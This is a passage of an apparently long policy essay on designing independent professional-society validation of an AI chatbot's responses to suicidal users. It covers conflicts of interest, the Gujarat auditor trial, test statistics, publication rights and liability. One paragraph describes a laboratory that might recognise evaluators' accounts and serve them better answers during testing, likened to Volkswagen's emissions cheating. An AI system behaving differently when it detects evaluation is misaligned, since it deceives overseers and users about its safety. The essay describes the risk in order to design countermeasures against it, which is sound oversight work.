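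Publicly funded panels can also have far fewer conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of interest in guideline panel members*, a BMJ editorial, discusses a study of North American guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol. On five of the guidelines, four of which were government-sponsored, only four of the 77 panellists appeared to have a conflict. On the others, 138 of 211 did. Government bodies may have appointed fewer specialists, so the gap does not show that they were better at managing conflicts among equally expert panellists.

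Public bodies still depend on people to declare their own interests. *Managing conflicts of interest in the UK National Institute for Health* reports interviews with 14 people who ran NICE's guideline centres or chaired its panels. They thought NICE's policy was comprehensive but not always easy to apply, and they had to take declarations "on trust".

Public money also exposes a guideline maker to pressure from politicians, which a profession can use to protect its work. In 1994 a US federal agency published a guideline on low back pain that found little support for surgery in most cases. As Richard Deyo and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997, angry back surgeons lobbied Congress, and the House of Representatives voted to end the agency's funding. The agency survived with a smaller budget and stopped writing guidelines.

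The Task Force has had similar trouble because US law requires most insurers to cover the services it recommends. In 2009 it advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties, and Congress told insurers to disregard the advice. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* that the health secretary can remove Task Force members at will and review their recommendations before they take effect. A secretary with strong opinions about medical AI could use the same power over any validator set up this way.

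Political control is sometimes proper, because elected politicians should decide how much a country spends on drugs. In December 2025 the British government agreed, as part of a medicines deal with the United States, to raise the amount that NICE considers reasonable to pay for an extra year of healthy life. A public body needs more protection from politicians when it judges whether a drug works, which is not a question for them to decide.

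### What disclosure does by itself

Disclosure is the only safeguard that every manual requires, but several experiments suggest that it does little good alone and can do harm. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers briefly saw a jar of coins and estimated the coins' value, with suggestions from advisers who had studied the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

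Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the volunteers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Disclosure seems to have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate, perhaps because they had given fair warning or because they expected volunteers to discount the advice. Volunteers who knew about the incentive did discount the advice, but by too little, and their estimates were less accurate than those of volunteers who did not know.

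Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser who disclosed a conflict of interest less, but felt more pressure to follow the advice. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A declaration printed in a guideline should therefore do less harm than one made face to face.

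Expert readers may not know how to use a disclosure either. In a trial with more than 800 peer reviewers at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues gave only some reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements (BMJ, 2019). The two groups rated the manuscripts' quality almost identically.

The best argument for disclosure is that it deters people from acquiring conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it. The finding may not apply to clinicians whose research depends on company money. Company ties among the psychiatric manual's authors increased after its publisher adopted a disclosure policy.

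Nearly all of these studies used small stakes or artificial tasks, and none tested a guideline panel. But they support the opinion of Niteesh Choudhry, who has studied guideline authors' ties to industry. He told Collier (2011) that societies should decide which relationships are permissible and "not say that disclosure alone will solve the problem".

### Auditors who don't work for the factory

All these rules try to manage a judge's conflicts of interest, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat removed the main conflict. Factories there that could pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who measured their emissions during three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too much pollution could lose the factory as a customer.

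Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Of 473 plants, about half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of a proper audit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which usually did not.
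- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

A 20% chance of a check is a bigger threat than it sounds. If an auditor invents ten readings and the engineers choose which to repeat independently of one another, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one invented reading (1 − 0.8^10).

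Under the old system, the auditors made up results. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59% did. The invented readings tended to fall just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limits, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
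| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. The new system also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, although the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

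Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The changes probably depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Even with checks, auditors who were not randomly assigned would still compete for customers by being lenient.

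The comparison with AI validation has limits. Engineers can measure smoke again with the same instruments and get roughly the right answer. A second panel of psychiatrists can regrade a chatbot's advice about sertraline, but if psychiatrists in general recommend referral too often, both panels will make the same mistake. Back-checks would therefore catch careless or bought verdicts but not bias that comes from professional interest. Gujarat's auditors were also fabricating data, which is easier to detect than a slight bias towards a sponsor. And the regulator could cut off a polluting plant's water and electricity, while an AI laboratory can ignore the result of a voluntary validation.

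Random assignment would still solve one problem that panel rules don't touch, because it would stop laboratories from shopping around for a lenient society.

### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The table below ranks safeguards by both the strength of the research and whether it found a benefit. Only the Gujarat trial measured a safeguard's effect on the outcome that mattered, pollution. For guidelines, the equivalent would be whether patients did better, and nobody has measured that. The rule that chairs should have no conflicts of interest is sensible, but it is not in the table because nobody has tested it directly.

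| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, central payment and back-checks together | Randomised trial in which false reports of compliance fell by about 80% | It concerned pollution, which instruments can measure |
| 2 | Methodologists without conflicts in charge | Strong recommendations fell by half in one guideline, and both sides valued the change | The guideline also applied GRADE more strictly |
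| 3 | More procedures for managing conflicts | Organisations with more of them recommended fewer patented products | Cautious organisations may adopt more procedures |
| 4 | Public funding | Fewer conflicts among panellists, and better scores for method | Politicians can interfere |
| 5 | Excluding everyone with a financial conflict | On FDA committees, expertise fell and approval votes rose | The drugs under review may have changed |
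| 6 | Recusal on trust | Conflicted panellists ignored it on 94 of 102 occasions in secret ballots | Enforced recusal might work much better |
| 7 | Disclosure alone | Experiments in which it made advice more biased | It may deter some people from taking on conflicts |

Disclosure ranks last as a remedy, but a society still needs it because recusal, exclusion and the minority rule all depend on knowing who has a conflict. The society can usually learn about payments from AI companies only from the panellists themselves.

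## How could a laboratory and a professional body set up a trustworthy validation?

The laboratory and the professional body should agree on the terms before anyone tests the model, because whoever dislikes the result will want to change them afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory asks a psychiatric society to validate how its chatbot answers adults who mention suicide in English-language text conversations. The society scores the answers' general quality with a rubric and counts severe failures, meaning answers that describe a method, encourage the user to go ahead or ignore a clear statement of intent.

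### Who pays, and who sits on the panel

The laboratory pays a flat fee into a fund. The fund passes the whole fee to the society before testing starts, so the society receives the same amount whether the chatbot passes or fails. If several societies qualify, the fund picks one at random, as the researchers did with Gujarat's auditors.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund, financed jointly by leading AI companies, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could start it. Pooling the money would stop a single laboratory from cutting off a validator's funding, but the companies could still do so together if their own association ran the fund. To prevent this, the trustees in this case come from outside the industry, and the laboratories commit their money for several years.

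METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It accepts free use of companies' models, partly for its own research and engineering. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A professional society that earned much of its income by licensing guidelines to the laboratory would not meet this standard.

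The society's oversight committee appoints the panel, and neither the laboratory nor the society's board can veto its choices. The 15 voting members are:

- five psychiatrists and two psychologists;
- two crisis-line workers and an emergency nurse;
- three people who have been suicidal or have lost a relative to suicide;
- two methodologists, one of whom chairs.

The psychiatrists on the panel can't win a vote on their own. Crisis-line workers know how to keep a frightened person talking by text, which a psychiatrist who sees patients by appointment may never have done. Someone who has been suicidal might tell the panel that she would have closed the chat window if the answer had opened with a phone number. That is one person's experience, but much of what the clinicians contribute will also be experience. Anyone who has taken money from this laboratory or a competitor in the past three years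 can't vote, although the panel can question them.

### The secret test set and access to the chatbot

The society keeps the test conversations secret so that the laboratory cannot train its model on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that the paper makes an exception for details that could contaminate later tests or help people misuse a model. The society follows this approach by publishing the rubric, the pass mark and 100 old conversations that it will not use again.

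Every test conversation passes through the laboratory's computers, so the laboratory could save the conversations. It could also recognise the society's accounts and give them more careful answers, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. The agreement forbids both, and the society runs a third of the test through ordinary accounts that the laboratory cannot identify. If the chatbot does noticeably worse on those, the society investigates before it publishes anything.

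Outsiders may also want the test set. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. Others probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames. Few medical societies have comparable defences, so this society pays a specialist company to store the test set.

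The laboratory provides the chatbot exactly as users get it, including its hidden instructions and safety filters, and promises not to suspend test accounts for mentioning suicide. It also supplies statistics on real conversations, such as how often users reveal their intentions only after several messages. Without these statistics, the society would have to guess how to make its tests realistic. The society does not need the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) because it can judge the chatbot's answers by reading them.

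If the laboratory refused these terms, the society could still test the public chatbot and publish the results. METR has published three evaluations without company involvement, all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But the society might not know which version of the model it was testing.

### How many test conversations are enough?

Suppose the society runs 300 independent test conversations and finds no severe failures. A chatbot that fails severely in 1% of conversations would still have a 4.9% chance of producing that result (0.99^300). The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. This follows the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* tests without a failure. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

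A failure rate of 1% could mean 10,000 bad answers in a million such conversations. A million is a realistic number. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was then more than a million people a week.

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the society needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. However, this rule would reject many good chatbots. One with a true failure rate of only 0.03% would have a 59% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 conversations. The society can avoid this by running a longer test and allowing a few failures:

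| Severe failures allowed | Conversations needed for a limit of 0.1% | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 0.03% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 41% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 58% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 79% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 90% |

The society chooses the rule that requires 7,750 conversations and allows three failures. It will have to explain this choice carefully, because a rule that allows no failures sounds safer to the public, even though all four rules set the same limit.

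The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. If the society wrote 300 scenarios and ran each about 26 times, and the chatbot handled each scenario the same way every time, the society would in effect have run only 300 tests. If many real users hint at suicide but every test user mentions it plainly, a pass reveals little about how the chatbot responds to hints.

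Clinicians can't easily read 7,750 conversations, so an AI judge flags suspicious answers for them. The society must then find out how many bad answers the judge misses. Reading 300 unflagged answers and finding nothing wrong would show only that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged answers are bad, and 1% is ten times the limit. Mixing in 100 answers that the panel has deliberately made bad is more efficient. If the judge flags all 100, by the rule of three it probably catches at least 97% of similar answers. Allowing for the 3% it might miss raises the limit only from 0.1% to about 0.103%. The deliberately bad answers need to be as subtle as real failures, or the judge will look better than it is.

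### Who may publish an unfavourable verdict

The society can publish any verdict without the laboratory's approval. METR's recent work with Anthropic shows why an outside evaluator also needs the right to publish its evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR saw training metrics, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, and that it interviewed staff.

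In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusion.

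A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December, because the information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He makes a good point that a company can share a secret with Parliament and still keep it from competitors.

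METR did remain free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An earlier exercise with four companies had weaker terms. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions.

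The psychiatric society's agreement deals with these problems in advance. A public register lists the test before it begins, so the public can see if a laboratory withdraws. The laboratory sees the draft verdict two weeks before publication and can correct factual errors. It can redact only users' private information and details that would help people get around the safety filters. An independent arbiter appointed by the fund reads the unredacted report and settles disputes over redactions. A laboratory should find these terms easier to accept than Anthropic would have, because a chatbot's answers about suicide reveal little about how to build a better model.

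### Versions, retests, expiry and appeals

The verdict specifies the exact version of the model, its hidden instructions and safety filters, and covers only use by adults writing in English. It does not cover the voice version, use by teenagers, or another company's product built on the same model.

Arnold & Porter describe several ways the FDA might handle updates to medical devices. It could let manufacturers simply document a change, or require them to get authorisation first. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer would agree in advance which changes it can make without a new submission. The society's agreement works similarly:

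| Event | What the society does |
|---|---|
| Change to the colour or layout of the app | Nothing |
| Change to the hidden instructions, safety filters or training | Quick test of 600 new conversations |
| New underlying model, or a severe failure in the quick test | Full test |
| New clinical guidance, or a death linked to the chatbot | The panel reviews the rubric and decides whether to retest |

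If an update raised the rate of severe failures to 0.5%, a quick test would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A chatbot whose rate was still 0.03% would fail at least once in 16% of quick tests, so one failure leads to a full test instead of immediately withdrawing the verdict.

Every verdict expires after six months, or 30 days after an update that the society has not tested. An outdated verdict therefore ends without the society having to accuse the laboratory of anything. The register shows the new status the same day.

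The laboratory can appeal against a failure, and users or clinicians can appeal against a pass. Three arbiters with no ties to either side hear the case. They can order a new test or ask the panel to justify a criterion, but they cannot change a score. The original verdict stays on the register, marked as under appeal. A second test gives a bad chatbot another chance to pass by luck, so the arbiters combine the results of both tests unless the first was faulty.

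### How the agreement could fail

| Failure | Sign that would reveal it | Term that counters it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by the payer | Independent graders fail answers that the society passed | Flat fee through the fund, and outside regrading of 20% of the answers |
| Protection of the profession | Many answers lose marks only for not recommending a psychiatrist, and the panel's other members object | Mixed panel, and written evidence for every criterion that requires a referral |
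| A borrowed name without real testing | Advertisements mention the society for users or products it never tested | Fixed wording for any publicity, and the society's right to correct it publicly |
| A stale verdict | The version on sale differs from the one on the register | Retests after updates, and automatic expiry |
| A lenient validator | The society passes a chatbot that the fund has secretly made unsafe | Random assignment, and a public record of every attempt |
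| False consensus | Panellists' private ratings are split but the final vote is unanimous | Private ratings before discussion, and publication of the split and any dissent |

Testing a professional society with a secretly unsafe chatbot is similar to how inspectors check medical laboratories, by sending them samples whose contents the inspectors already know. This test would catch a careless society more reliably than a biased one, because even a society that wanted to please the AI laboratory would probably reject an obviously dangerous chatbot.

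Protection of the profession is harder to detect. Suppose the psychiatrists want every user who mentions suicide to see a psychiatrist, while the crisis-line workers think many just need someone to talk to. If there is no good evidence either way, requiring the panel to justify each criterion will not resolve the disagreement. The panel should publish the chatbot's score with and without that criterion, so readers can see whether the verdict depends on it.

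### Liability and competition law

People who rely on a professional society's published verdicts can sue it. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court held the American Association of Blood Banks partly liable to a man who had caught HIV from a transfusion, because the association had not recommended a test that could have screened out some infected blood. Three years later, a California appeals court decided that the association owed no duty of care to another infected patient. A psychiatric society's legal risk would therefore depend heavily on where a patient's family sued.

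The society could also be sued for lending its name. In 1969 another California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the shoes carried the magazine's seal. The society's agreement therefore requires any advertisement that mentions its verdict to state which users and version the verdict covers.

The fund buys the society liability insurance, and the laboratory promises not to sue over a verdict the society gives in good faith. The laboratory could offer to cover the society's legal costs instead, but then a society that had failed the laboratory's product would depend on the laboratory's goodwill to pay.

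Competition law matters because a verdict can exclude a product from the market. Volunteers on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, including an executive of a dominant manufacturer, used a letter from the society to suggest that a rival's boiler safety device was dangerous. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme. A psychiatric society that let a competing laboratory's adviser influence a verdict could face a similar claim.

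Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1990 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the American Medical Association for organising a boycott of chiropractors. The association argued that it was protecting patients, but it had not shown that this required a boycott. The psychiatric society is therefore safer if it publishes its verdicts and reasons, applies the same criteria and fees to every laboratory, and leaves members free to recommend a chatbot that failed. These are US cases, and a society elsewhere would need local legal advice.

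### What stays with the laboratory and the regulator

The laboratory still decides whether to release the chatbot and is responsible for harm the chatbot causes. It also monitors real conversations, because only the laboratory can see them all. If it finds the chatbot describing suicide methods, it fixes the fault immediately and tells the society afterwards.

A regulator decides whether the law allows the product on the market and can order its withdrawal, whereas the society can only withdraw its verdict. A regulator may also be able to demand information that a society has to negotiate for. Draft European rules on general-purpose models, for example, would let the European Commission require access to model weights and to everything a developer's own employees can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed these rules. If a general chatbot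 falls outside the FDA's rules, the society's contract might be the only external check, and the laboratory could decline to renew it.

### Are these terms worth the cost and delay?

A rough budget for the first full validation might be:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Panel: 15 people for 60 hours each, at $150 an hour | $135,000 |
| Writing and running 7,750 conversations, at $20 each | $155,000 |
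| Clinicians' time to read flagged answers | $15,000 |
| Staff, security, insurance and outside regrading | $200,000 |
| Total | $505,000 |

If the validation led a large laboratory to reduce severe failures from 1% to 0.1%, it would prevent 9,000 bad answers in a million conversations, at about $56 each. That seems well worth paying when the answers concern suicide. If the chatbot was already that safe, the laboratory would gain only reassurance. For a startup with 10,000 such conversations a year, the same improvement would prevent 90 bad answers in the first year, at about $5,600 each. The fund could charge small companies less and use the same test set for several products, although each use would make the test set more likely to leak.

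Delay can also harm users. Suppose the current version gives a bad answer in 0.2% of a million conversations a month, and an update would cut this to 0.1%. Each month the laboratory waits for a verdict, users get 1,000 extra bad answers. But if the update raised the rate to 0.5%, releasing it untested would add 3,000 bad answers a month. The quick test is a reasonable compromise because an AI judge can check 600 conversations in a day or two. If the update passes, the laboratory can release it while the society completes any full test.

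A society with a smaller budget could use a smaller panel or accept a limit of 0.2%, which would halve the number of test conversations. It should not give up the right to publish, the public register or the expiry date to save money, since these cost very little. If the laboratory refuses them, the society should probably turn down the work.
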